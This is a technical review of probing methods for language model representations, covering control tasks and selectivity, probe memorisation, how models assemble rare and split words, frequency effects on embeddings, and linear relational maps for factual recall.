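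A low selectivity is harder to interpret, since it depends on how difficult the control task is. Hewitt and Liang also had probes pick out the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word type had one fixed answer, which was either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A multilayer probe on ELMo's first layer did slightly worse on the real task than on the control, giving a selectivity of −1.0. Yet it scored 92.5 on the real task, compared with 86.5 on the untrained network, so the trained vectors did make the grammar easier to predict.

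Newer models show the same difficulty. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, in six languages. Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural. For the lexeme, or base form (such as "walk" for "walked"), it was close to zero, even where accuracy was high. They take this as a sign that the probes rely on surface correlations. But low selectivity is to be expected for lexemes, because nearly every word form has only one, which makes the real task a lookup from words to labels, much like the control.

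Their error analysis also shows that highly selective probes can still do worse on rare items. The inflection probes made most of their mistakes on less frequent categories, such as comparatives and superlatives. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### When the two baselines disagree

Hewitt and Liang assumed that representations can't encode random labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. But the probe first has to identify the word, which is easier from some representations than others. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran both kinds of baseline on GPT-2. They tested two ordinary probes and a method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors. The prefix goes before the input and steers the frozen model into producing the tag itself.

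| Method | Real task, pretrained | Control task, pretrained | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The prefix is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, at 19.8 points, and the linear probe is the best, at 40.8. But the prefix is the best when the methods are judged on the network with random weights, because it learns almost nothing there. All three methods also did worse on the control task with random weights than with the pretrained model, so control accuracy reflects both the probe and the representation.

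The untrained GPT-2 is a much weaker baseline than Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which scored 93.8 on part of speech. Architecture may not be the main reason, because the data and probes also differ, and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data. Beating an untrained network can therefore be hard or very easy, depending on the setup. The low score also shows the limits of the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues. A randomly initialised GPT-2 almost certainly gives different prompts different vectors, but the multilayer probe learned fewer than half of the random labels from them.

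Control tasks are awkward to build for names, because a name can span several words and it isn't obvious how to extend a random label for each word to a whole name. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part of speech in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer in all but Igbo. For named entity recognition, they used randomly re-initialised models instead.

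### The objection that memorising is no fault

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but reject control tasks as a way to choose between them. Part of their argument is that a control task is trivial. They describe a "probe" with no learned parameters at all. If the word occurred in the training set, it returns the label from there, and if not, it returns the most common label overall. On a control task its accuracy is

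1 − u·e

where u is the share of test occurrences whose word is missing from the training set, and e is how often the most common label is wrong. As u is 1 − s and e is 1 − g, this equals the ceiling given above. With u = 0.05 and e = 0.87, it again comes to 95.7%. The best possible solution to a control task is thus a pure lookup table.

Choosing probes for high selectivity may mean choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question this choice because memorisation is part of knowing a language, as in learning words. They also object that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. With real tags, this ambiguity limits how well a lookup of one tag per word can do. Zhang and Bowman's most-frequent-tag baseline, which is such a lookup, scored only 89.9.

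The deeper disagreement is about what probing should measure. Pimentel and colleagues argue that it should measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's errors can only lead it to underestimate this amount, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task from it.

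If every sentence gives different vectors, the vectors together contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. A perfect probe would then measure a fact about the language and nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues accept this odd consequence of their argument. They assumed without proof that the vectors are all different. Nikolaou and colleagues have since proved a version of this for left-to-right models, though not for BERT, the model in the 2020 experiments.

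Those experiments compared BERT's vectors with two kinds of static vector, fastText and one-hot, in eleven languages. FastText builds a word's vector partly from its character sequences, so an unseen word can share pieces with familiar ones. A one-hot vector only marks which word it is. The figures below are the bits of uncertainty about part of speech that remained when using the best probe the researchers could train.

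| Language | Words in training set | No vector | BERT | fastText | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 |

In six of the eleven languages, including Basque and Tamil, BERT did no better than fastText. In theory that can't happen, because a BERT vector determines the word and therefore its fastText vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning that mapping from a limited training set.

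One-hot vectors do worst where data is scarce. They give a probe no useful information about words missing from its training data, and a small Tamil training set leaves out many words. On Tamil, fastText vectors leave less than a third as much uncertainty about the labels, very likely because fastText builds them from pieces of words, which unseen words can share with words in the training set.

The objection holds when selectivity is used to choose a probe for measuring how much a vector reveals about a label, because that purpose gives no reason to prefer a probe that memorises poorly. But a drop in accuracy on unseen words also depends on what the probe can extract from its training examples. Pimentel and colleagues grant that this ease of extraction matters and that their framework doesn't capture it. They note that learning a table of random word vectors would take a training set containing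 every word in the vocabulary. A probe that relies on such a table therefore fails on unseen words, even if their vectors contain all the information it needs. Later work on usable information and description length tries to measure ease of extraction directly.

### Making seen and unseen words comparable

Rather than estimate how much a probe could memorise, one can measure how much its accuracy on the real task depends on having met the word. The unseen words then have to resemble the seen ones in every other respect. Rosa and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*, achieve this with a random split:

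1. Divide the training sentences at random into two halves, and label one half "seen" and the other "unseen".
2. Train the probe on the seen half only.
3. Run it on the usual test set.
4. Count a test word as seen if it occurs in the seen half and not in the unseen half.
5. Count it as unseen if it occurs in the unseen half and not in the seen half.
6. Compare accuracy on the two groups, and ignore all other words.

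Each word is assigned to a group at random, so on average the two groups have the same frequencies, parts of speech and kinds of spelling. Any systematic gap between them must arise because the probe was trained on one group and not the other. Rosa and colleagues repeat the procedure ten times with new splits and pool the results.

They tried it on a transformer that translates Czech into English, again probing for part of speech. Each cell gives accuracy on seen and unseen words, with the gap in brackets.

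| Training sentences | Static, linear | Static, multilayer | Contextual, linear | Contextual, multilayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.5 / 74.3 (24.1) | 98.5 / 76.6 (21.8) | 90.5 / 87.3 (3.3) | 97.7 / 93.3 (4.4) |
| 1,000 | 97.0 / 82.8 (14.2) | 97.7 / 89.8 (7.9) | 94.7 / 93.9 (0.8) | 96.8 / 94.9 (1.9) |
| 10,000 | 95.2 / 85.3 (10.0) | 98.7 / 93.5 (5.2) | 95.7 / 95.5 (0.2) | 98.0 / 96.2 (1.8) |
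| 30,000 | 93.5 / 88.0 (5.4) | 98.4 / 94.2 (4.1) | 95.8 / 95.9 (0.0) | 97.7 / 96.1 (1.6) |

For static vectors and a linear probe, the accuracy gap between seen and unseen words shrinks from 24.1 points to 5.4 as the training set grows. Accuracy on unseen words rises, while accuracy on seen words falls, presumably because a linear probe can't fit thousands of individual words and fits broader patterns instead. With contextual vectors, the linear probe's gap shrinks from 3.3 points to zero. The 3.3 is uncertain, because with only 50 sentences the accuracy on unseen words varied by more than that between splits.

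Rosa and colleagues conclude that the stronger, multilayer probe memorises more than the linear one. That is true for contextual vectors, but their figures show that the multilayer probe has the smaller gap for static vectors. It was also more accurate on unseen words, with both kinds of vector and every training set size they tried. This supports Pimentel and colleagues. A probe that can memorise a lot can have a wider gap and still do better on unseen words, so low selectivity alone is a poor reason to expect it to fail on them.

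The method rarely treats common words as unseen, because a word that occurs in n training sentences has a chance of about (1/2)^n of falling entirely in the unseen half. That is 50% for a word in one sentence, 3% for a word in five and 0.1% for a word in ten. The results therefore concern words that are rare in the probe's data. These words needn't be rare for the model, whose vocabulary consisted of the 25,000 most frequent words in its own, separate training text.

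### Keeping test words out of training

A more direct approach is to divide the vocabulary itself between the probe's training and test data. In *The Lazy Encoder*, Bisazza and Tump (2018) studied networks that translate from French. They first showed how misleading the results can be when the training and test data share words. They gave a random half of the vocabulary one label and the other half another. A linear classifier predicted this meaningless label from static word vectors with 86% accuracy, and a non-linear one with 98%.

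They then split the 30,000-word vocabulary at random into two sets of 15,000. They trained the probe only on occurrences of words from the first set and tested it only on occurrences of words from the second. They did this with five different splits and averaged the results. Probes on the static vectors now predicted tense, number and gender no better than guessing the most common answer, for both frequent and rare words. Probes on the network's contextual vectors still beat the guess on all three, so the information about these properties that generalised to new words came from the sentence.

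This split allows common words in the test, unlike symmetric sampling. But Rosa and colleagues see a possible leak, because the training sentences still contain the held-out words, and the vectors of neighbouring words carry some information about them. Their method avoids this by excluding sentences that contain the unseen words from the probe's training data. This is only feasible for rare words, because few natural sentences lack words like "the". Using sentences of invented words is another way to avoid the leak.

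The equivalent for probes of facts about people is to keep every test person out of the training set, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. The probe then can't memorise a test person's occupation, but it may still memorise parts of names, such as a surname that a test person shares with people in the training set. Rosa and colleagues note a similar limitation of their method, which controls for whole words and leaves parts of words to the researcher's judgement.

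In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tested whether a language model's vectors show that the model has memorised a passage, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. A linear probe trained to separate one memorised passage from one paraphrase scored a perfect 1.000 on every model they tested, but only because the probe had memorised the tokens of the two texts. They therefore left out one passage and its paraphrase at a time, trained the probe on all the other pairs, and tested it on the missing pair, with 24 different neutral openings placed in front of each text.

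Even on held-out strings, a probe can score well without detecting memorisation. When Rupa and Andy had probes separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised, accuracy on the held-out pair still reached about 0.7 in the middle of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in Mistral-7B. They subtract this figure from the accuracy on memorised passages. In an experiment with seven passages, the remaining difference averaged 0.323 across the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and 0.188 in a copy with random weights, which can't have memorised any text. More than half of the apparent signal was therefore present without pretraining, even though the probe had not been trained on the test passage.

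## How the vector of a rare word is built and where it lies

A probe that has memorised nothing can still do worse on rare words, because their vectors may differ from those of common words. A language model usually has to build a rare word's vector from fragments of the word, and some of the word's properties may be lost in the process. The vector may also lie far from those of common words, in a region that the probe's training data didn't cover. Retraining the probe on rare words helps with this second problem, but it can't recover a property that the vectors have lost.

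### How a model assembles a split word

Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols, thousands of times over. Rare words stay in pieces, and the pieces need not mean anything. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Llama-2-7B tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The same tokenizer uses two tokens for "Hawaii" but four for "hawaii".

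The rarer a name is, the more likely a tokenizer is to split it into several tokens. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) checked 3,757 American first names in four models. The rank correlation between a name's frequency in the pretraining text and whether it was a single token ranged from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. BERT had a single token for 62% of the names they classed as white and male, but for only 8% of those they classed as Black and female. A probe that does worse on rare first names may therefore be doing worse on split names, or on the names of particular groups.

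Llama-2-7B splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", even though the name isn't rare. Three teams have studied how this 32-layer model handles split words. The layer numbers below count from 0 and are typical of split words, but nobody measured them on "Calgary".

Before the first layer, the vector at "ary" in "Calgary" is the same as in any other word that contains this token, so it holds no information about "Cal" or "g". Attention adds that information. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly the last token of a two-token word attends to the token before it. This attention was high in the first two or three layers, well above the attention a single-token word gives to the word before it, and then fell by up to 90%.

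Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out what attention and the MLPs each contribute to a word's vector. They split words that are single tokens in Llama-2-7B and measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the split and intact words near the end of the network. This is 1 if the vectors point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.91 for "po·or" but only 0.48 for "err·or". They then ran "err·or" again, replacing the output of a single component at "or" with that component's output in "po·or". Across 6,409 such pairs, which share their last token, replacing the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap in similarity to the other word (here, "poor"). In pairs that share their first token instead, such as "fo·lder" and "fo·od", the same replacement closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the MLP output of layer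 1 closed 53%. So attention carries information about the earlier fragment to the last token, and the MLP combines it with the last token's own vector.

This use of attention is mostly specific to split words. Replacing the attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words and, on the same measure, 6% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

In a three-token word, the middle token also passes on information from the first. The vector at "g" draws on "Cal", and the vector at "ary" then draws on both. Busigin and Pinter count a word as assembled when replacing the last token's whole vector closes 80% of the gap. Two-token words reached this point by layer 2, three-token words by layer 5 and six-token words by layer 6. The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance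 between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers to assemble a word, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10.

By layers 5 to 7, the vector at a word's last token usually represents the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues substituted this vector for a word in a new prompt and instructed the model to repeat that word. Llama-2-7B wrote out all the tokens of the original word in 64% of cases.

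Meanwhile, the separate fragments become harder to find. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the current token and its neighbours from a vector. At the last token of a split word, accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but not at other tokens. Accuracy fell in the same way for names of several words, such as "Star Wars". A linear probe may therefore fail to find "Cal" in a vector from which the model could still write out "Calgary". But for their main test of names, Feucht and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so it had already learned nearly all of these names. It is still unknown whether the last token of an obscure person's name loses its fragments in the same way.

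### When assembly fails

Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 22.6% of the multi-token words from the vector at any layer. They suggest the model has no stored entry for these words. Some failures could instead come from the method, because a vector can hold a word in a form that doesn't work as an input to the first layer.

A model can fail to recall a fact about a name when it doesn't assemble the name's tokens properly. Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for the capitals of countries whose names are single tokens. It was right 95% of the time with the names intact and 88% with the names split in two. They then deleted the MLP outputs that carried the country's name, about 5% of the layers, and accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of MLP outputs at random left it at 74%. The model's weights still stored the capitals, but the model often couldn't retrieve them without first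 assembling the name. An occupation probe would presumably fail on a badly assembled name for the same reason.

In an example from Busigin and Pinter, the model predicts sensible next words such as "technology" when "advanced" is split as "ad·vanced". When it is split as "advance·d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word. The model's top prediction matched the one for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits most similar to the intact word, and 24% of the time among the least similar fifth.

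They could also predict such failures from layer 2. Their probe is the difference between the average vectors of the best-assembled and worst-assembled fifths of the words. Given one well-assembled and one badly assembled word, both new to the probe, it ranked them correctly 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% for words in Wikipedia sentences. Leaving out the middle three fifths made the task easier.

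This would be a useful way to sort rare names before probing them, but nobody has validated it on rare names. The method compares each split word with its intact single-token version, and rare names have none. Artificial splits also differ from natural ones. Llama-2-7B was trained on "Cal·g·ary" every time the city came up in its pretraining text, but it had little or no chance to learn that "err" followed by "or" means "error". A natural split could therefore work better than an artificial one for a fairly well-known name, but the model had little chance to learn the combination of fragments in a name that occurred only twice.

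### The token and the layer to read

A researcher who probes a name split into several tokens has to pick one of its vectors or combine several. In a left-to-right model, the vector at "Cal" contains no information from the rest of "Calgary", so a probe that reads only that vector can't identify the name. Averaging the vectors mixes the last one, which is the only one computed from the whole name, with incomplete ones. Neither choice affects a single-token name, so either could lower a probe's accuracy on rare names even if the model combined the tokens of every name perfectly.

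Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared two of these options for grammatical tags in three languages. Reading the last unit of the word was always better than averaging. In Czech, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6% for subword units and from 84.9% to 88.3% for characters. The gain was larger for characters because the average includes more vectors that cover only part of the word. With BERT, many researchers read the first fragment. This does less harm because BERT's attention runs in both directions, so the first fragment can draw on the later ones.

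The choice of layer can also affect the measured gap between common and rare names. At layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, a common name that is a single token needs no assembly, while the model is still combining the pieces of a rare name split into three tokens. A probe's accuracy at that layer would be lower on the rare names, but the gap might shrink a few layers later. Comparing the two groups at several layers helps show whether it does.

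### Words, subwords and characters

A model that builds a word's vector from its letters can use the word's spelling even when the word is new. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) tested how much this helps in networks that translate Arabic into Hebrew. One version had a separate vector for each word, and the other computed each word's vector from its characters. The researchers froze both versions and trained a probe with one hidden layer to predict part of speech.

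| Advantage of characters over words, in points | All words | Words unseen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 14.3 | 37.6 |
| Full grammatical tags | 14.5 | 32.7 |

The advantage of character-based vectors over word-based ones was larger for rarer words. Arabic spelling explains much of this advantage, because the definite article is a prefix, "Al-", and many plurals have regular endings. Probes on the word-based vectors often mistook a noun with the article for one without it, but probes on the character-based vectors rarely did. For common words, the word-based network had seen enough examples to learn the same distinctions without using their spelling.

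The 2019 paper used a linear probe, covered German, Czech, Russian and English, and added subwords from byte-pair encoding and from Morfessor, a program that tends to cut words at meaningful boundaries ("shoot·ing" where byte-pair encoding gives "sho·oting"). Characters did best on grammatical tags, followed by Morfessor, byte-pair encoding and whole words. The order was the same for rare and unseen words, where the gaps were widest. Characters beat whole words by as much as 14 points in the languages with richer word forms, but by only 1.2 points in English.

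Both kinds of subword work better than characters for relations between words, such as which noun is the subject of a verb. Characters thus help a probe with properties that can be inferred from a word's spelling. They would probably do little for an occupation probe, since a person's job can seldom be inferred from their name.

The best-known evidence about meaning comes from BERT. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Rare Words*, had it complete sentences such as "A lime is a ___". BERT's top answers for "lime" included "lemon" and "fruit", but for "kumquat" they were "noun", "horse" and "dog". Schick and Schütze called a word rare if it occurred fewer than 10 times in a Wikipedia corpus of just under a billion words, medium if it occurred 10 to 99 times, and frequent if it occurred at least 100 times. They then replaced BERT's input vectors with new ones that a separate small network built from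 a word's overlapping letter sequences and from sentences containing the word. They left the rest of BERT unchanged. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the first correct answer for the smaller of two BERT models.

| Task | Input vectors | Rare | Medium | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite ("new", "old") | BERT's own | 0.149 | 0.089 | 0.390 |
| | new | 0.449 | 0.511 | 0.482 |
| Category ("lingonberry", "fruit") | BERT's own | 0.276 | 0.327 | 0.416 |
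| | new | 0.300 | 0.343 | 0.377 |
| Related item ("samosa", "pizza") | BERT's own | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.294 |
| | new | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.262 |

BERT's layers can evidently do more with rare words when they get better input vectors than BERT's own. The gains are largest for opposites, where BERT's split often hides the crucial part of the word. BERT cuts "unaccessible" into "una·cc·ess·ible", so the prefix "un-" is not a separate piece. The small network uses every letter sequence and doesn't have to choose a split. But the set of rare opposites has only about 40 words, and for the other two tasks the new vectors close less than half of the gap between rare and frequent words. No split would help with words like "salsify", because no part of the word has a meaning of its own.

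The new vectors also contain information from the sentences given to the small network. Schick and Schütze note that BERT's pretraining text was larger and included Wikipedia. So the information was probably available to BERT in pretraining, but BERT didn't use it well.

Another way to measure the effect of splitting words into pieces is to train a model on whole words. In *Pretraining without Wordpieces*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave BERT vocabularies of 500,000 to 1.9 million whole words. When they hid a word in a Wikipedia sentence, the 500,000-word version filled in low-frequency words correctly 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.3% for ordinary BERT. The comparison is unfair to ordinary BERT, because it had only one blank to fill and can't fit a word of several pieces into one blank.

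Their tagging results are a better guide. After fine-tuning on CoNLL-2003, the whole-word models beat BERT by 0.6 to 0.7 points at recognising names. In part-of-speech tagging, two of them matched BERT, and a third, which started from ready-made GloVe vectors, beat it by 1.4 points. Splitting words into fragments seems to do little damage when the sentence gives strong clues and training can adjust the whole model. It can even help, since fragments are the only information a model has about a word it has never seen. In the tests by Algayres and colleagues, one of the whole-word models fell to chance on words it had seen once.

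### Where rare words lie

A word's vector often reveals how common the word is. Wolfe and Caliskan describe two 2018 studies of this. Mu and Viswanath found that the two directions in which static word vectors vary most carry information about frequency, and that removing such information improved the vectors on tests of word similarity. Gong and colleagues found that rare and common words lie in separate regions, so a rare word can be far from a common word of similar meaning. A linear regression can also recover a good part of a token's log frequency from its vector in the embedding tables of many newer models.

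One explanation is how training updates the embedding table. A token's input vector changes in response to text that contains the token, so a rare token's vector stays close to its random starting point. Some models use the same table for input and output, and in those models training also pushes the vectors of wrong candidates away from the current context. A rare token receives many of these pushes for each time it is the right prediction. Rare tokens also receive similar pushes, which would move their vectors in a common direction.

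Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, checked for frequency effects in three newer model families. They tracked each token's embedding across versions of a model saved after the early phase of training and measured its average distance from its mean position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which process text from left to right, this distance correlated with log frequency at about −0.5, so the embeddings of rarer tokens tended to move more. In the two sizes of EuroBERT, which learns by filling in hidden words, the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1.

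Bernas and colleagues interpret the movement as random fluctuation around a settled position. Some of it could also be slow progress toward that position, since a rare token gets few updates and its vector may still be moving there after those of common tokens have settled. Either way, the position of a rare token's vector in the released model depends partly on when training happened to stop, which would add noise for a probe.

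These results are about tokens, but a rare name can consist entirely of common tokens. Nothing in the embedding table then marks the name as rare, so any sign of its rarity has to arise as the model combines the tokens. There is some evidence that this happens. Kaplan and colleagues compared 10,000 real words with nonsense words made by shuffling the same tokens. At layer 13 of Llama-2-7B, a classifier based on the four nearest vectors could tell them apart with 89% accuracy. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete. An unfamiliar combination of familiar tokens can thus end up in a different region from real words. The same may be true of names that were rare in the training data, though the experiment compared only words and nonsense.

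The evidence for names comes from older models. Wolfe and Caliskan collected 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "Taylor" and replaced it with each first name in their study, so every name appeared in the same sentences. For each name, they averaged the cosine similarity between its vectors in different sentences. In all four models, a rarer name's vectors tended to be more similar across sentences, which means the surrounding sentence influenced them less. The rank correlations between frequency and similarity ranged from −0.52 to −0.76.

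Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had overfitted rare names to the few contexts in which they had occurred. They based this partly on a second result, that the vectors of rare names move further from their starting points as they pass through the layers. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022), Wolfe reports a bug in that measurement and finds no significant relationship with frequency after correcting it. The finding about context still stands, but splitting names into fragments may explain part of it. The later fragments of a name draw on the earlier ones, which are the same in every sentence, so the rest of the sentence has proportionally less influence on them.

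When context affects a word's vector less, this matters most for properties that the sentence supplies. If a text introduces "the cellist Wei Zhang", the name's vector may contain less information about the profession when the name is rare. For a fact stored in the model's weights, a vector that changes little between sentences could even help.

### Lost signal and shifted position

A simple model shows how weaker information and a different position affect a probe. Suppose a property has two values, such as musician and non-musician, which we write as y = +1 and y = −1. Let the vector of an item with frequency f be

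h = α(f)·y·v + β(f)·u + noise

Here v is the direction that distinguishes the two values, and u is the direction along which vectors shift with frequency. α(f) is how strongly the vector expresses the property, and β(f) is how far it has shifted along u.

A linear probe adds up the entries of h with its learned weights and predicts +1 if the total is above a threshold. Take the threshold as zero and measure everything in units of the noise in that total. Let m be the contribution of the property term (the signal) and d the contribution of the frequency term (the offset), compared with common items. If both values are equally common, accuracy is

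½·[Φ(m + d) + Φ(m − d)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Items | Signal m | Offset d | Accuracy | Accuracy with a refitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2 | 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Rare, half the signal | 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Rare, shifted | 2 | 1 | 92.0% | 97.7% |
| Rare, half the signal and shifted | 1 | 1 | 73.9% | 84.1% |

Halving the signal brings the two groups of scores closer together, so they overlap more and no threshold can separate them as well as before. An offset moves both groups by the same amount, so moving the threshold by that amount restores the full 97.7%. Refitting a probe on rare items can therefore test whether its errors come from an offset or a weaker signal.

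Even without refitting the probe, unequal error rates for the two groups of rare items suggest a shift, provided that the groups are equally easy to classify. With half the signal, the probe is wrong equally often about musicians and non-musicians, whereas with an offset of 1 it correctly classifies 99.9% of one group and 84.1% of the other.

An offset arises only if the probe's weights have a component along the frequency direction. Suppose that u and v are at an angle of 60 degrees and that rare items lie 2 units further along u than common ones. Training only on common items doesn't penalize a component along u, so the probe's weights point along v. Rare items then get an offset of 2 × cos 60° = 1, as in the table. If half of the training items are rare, the probe's weights can tilt slightly away from u. Accuracy is then about 97% on both groups, which is less than a point lower for common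 items and about 5 points higher for rare ones. The drop in accuracy on rare items can therefore depend heavily on whether the training set included them.

Failed assembly fits this model less well, because it can remove the signal from some names and leave others unchanged. If 28.5% of rare names had no signal and the rest had the full signal of 2, overall accuracy would be 84.1%, the same as if every name had lost half its signal. Doubling the noise in every vector would also give 84.1%, since it has the same effect as halving the signal. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, and refitting the threshold would not fix any of them.

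### A word seen once

The signal α(f) need not fade as frequency falls, as Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze (2016) show in *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations*. They generated 100,000 three-word sentences from an artificial grammar. Half had the form a–v–b and half the form c–w–d, with ten different words for each letter, so each word occurred about 5,000 times. They then added 20 sentences, each with a new middle word that occurred nowhere else. Ten of these words stood between an a-word and a b-word, and ten between a c-word and a d-word.

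Next, they trained static vectors on this text in six ways, and trained a linear classifier on the frequent words to predict whether a word can occur between a c-word and a d-word. They tested it on the 20 words that had occurred once. The classifier got all 20 right with each of the five kinds of learned vector, but only 10 right, which is chance, with the sixth kind, made from weighted counts of neighbouring words.

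The vectors differ because only the learned models use information about how other words behave. A count vector for a word seen once has just two entries above zero, one for its left neighbour and one for its right. The learned models had already picked up from thousands of sentences that the ten c-words behave alike, as do the ten d-words, so a single occurrence between any c-word and any d-word gave the new word nearly the same vector as the frequent words of its class.

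In the count-based failure, the classifier put all 20 words in the same class, so its 50% accuracy doesn't show whether there was a usable signal. Either there was no signal, or there was a usable one with a large offset, in which case a new threshold would have fixed the classifier.

Rare words are much easier to learn in the grammar than in real text. Every sentence in the grammar is enough to identify the class of its middle word, and class, much like part of speech, is a pattern shared by many frequent words. A person's occupation, by contrast, is a separate fact for each person. If the only sentence about someone in the pretraining text gives her birthplace, the model can't learn her occupation from it, however good it is at learning from one example.

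## How often a fact must appear before a linear probe can read it

Researchers usually estimate that, in models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, a fact such as a person's occupation has to appear one or two thousand times in pretraining before a linear map can read it from the vector of the person's name. That number is an average over groups of facts, however, and experiments with invented people suggest that the variety of wording also matters, perhaps as much as the count.

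### From the subject's vector to the answer's

Most of this work splits a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). A linear relational embedding is a linear map, for one relation, from the subject's vector to the vector from which the model outputs the object. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* introduced a way to extract this map from a language model without training a probe.

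Let s be the representation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in some middle layer. Let o be the final-layer representation at the end of the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", from which the model predicts "trumpet". Everything the model computes in between is a complicated function F, with o = F(s). The method replaces F with a straight-line approximation. For one example subject with vector s_i, it computes the Jacobian J_i, a table of how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly. For vectors near s_i,

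F(s) ≈ F(s_i) + J_i(s − s_i) = J_i·s + b_i, where b_i = F(s_i) − J_i·s_i

An approximation built around one trumpeter might not work for a cellist, so the method averages J_i and b_i over eight subjects of the same relation, which gives W and b. During each computation the other seven examples stand in front of the prompt, to make clear what kind of answer should follow. The finished map is

LRE(s) = βWs + b

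The factor β corrects for the fact that the averaged Jacobian makes changes in o too small. For the model GPT-J it is 2.25.

This map has little opportunity to memorise its examples, as a trained probe can, because it comes from the model's own computation on eight of them. It also can't be relying only on the name's tokens, because it works badly when applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer has processed it. For the sport a person plays, the map works from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then fails abruptly, possibly because later layers replace information about the person with information about the next word.

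The paper scores each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the researchers take the output vector o′ for someone who does play it, such as Cat Stevens, and compute the change in s that should produce it:

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

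They use a low-rank approximation of the inverse because an exact inverse would magnify the least important directions in W. They add Δs to Davis's vector and run the rest of the model. The edit succeeds if the top prediction is now "guitar". Causality is the share of edits that succeed.

Neither score measures whether the answer is true. A map can be perfectly faithful to a model whose answers are all wrong, and faithfulness is easy to achieve when the model gives the same answer for every subject, as models often do early in training. Both scores also count only the first token of the answer, which is often "University" when the question is which university a person attended.

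### Counting facts in the training batches

Some relations have good linear maps and others have very poor ones. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) tests whether pretraining counts explain the difference, starting with the 25 factual relations from the earlier dataset. The analysis leaves out one relation because 74% of its answers were "Antarctica". The other 24 include a country's largest city, a person's mother and a star's constellation.

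They studied GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data in the order used for training. For OLMo, they counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. They could therefore total the co-occurrences in each model's training data up to each of eight checkpoints (saved versions), from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. For GPT-J, they could only use counts of documents in the Pile.

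Co-occurrence counts only approximate how often texts state a fact, since a text can mention Miles Davis and a trumpet without connecting them. The approximation works better for some relations than for others. For eight common-sense relations that Merullo and colleagues added, the correlation between counts and causality was only 0.42. One of those examples has "researching history" as its subject, but a text can explain what a historian does without using that phrase.

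For the factual relations, the average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the number of subject occurrences and 0.59 for object occurrences. How often the two appear together seems to matter most.

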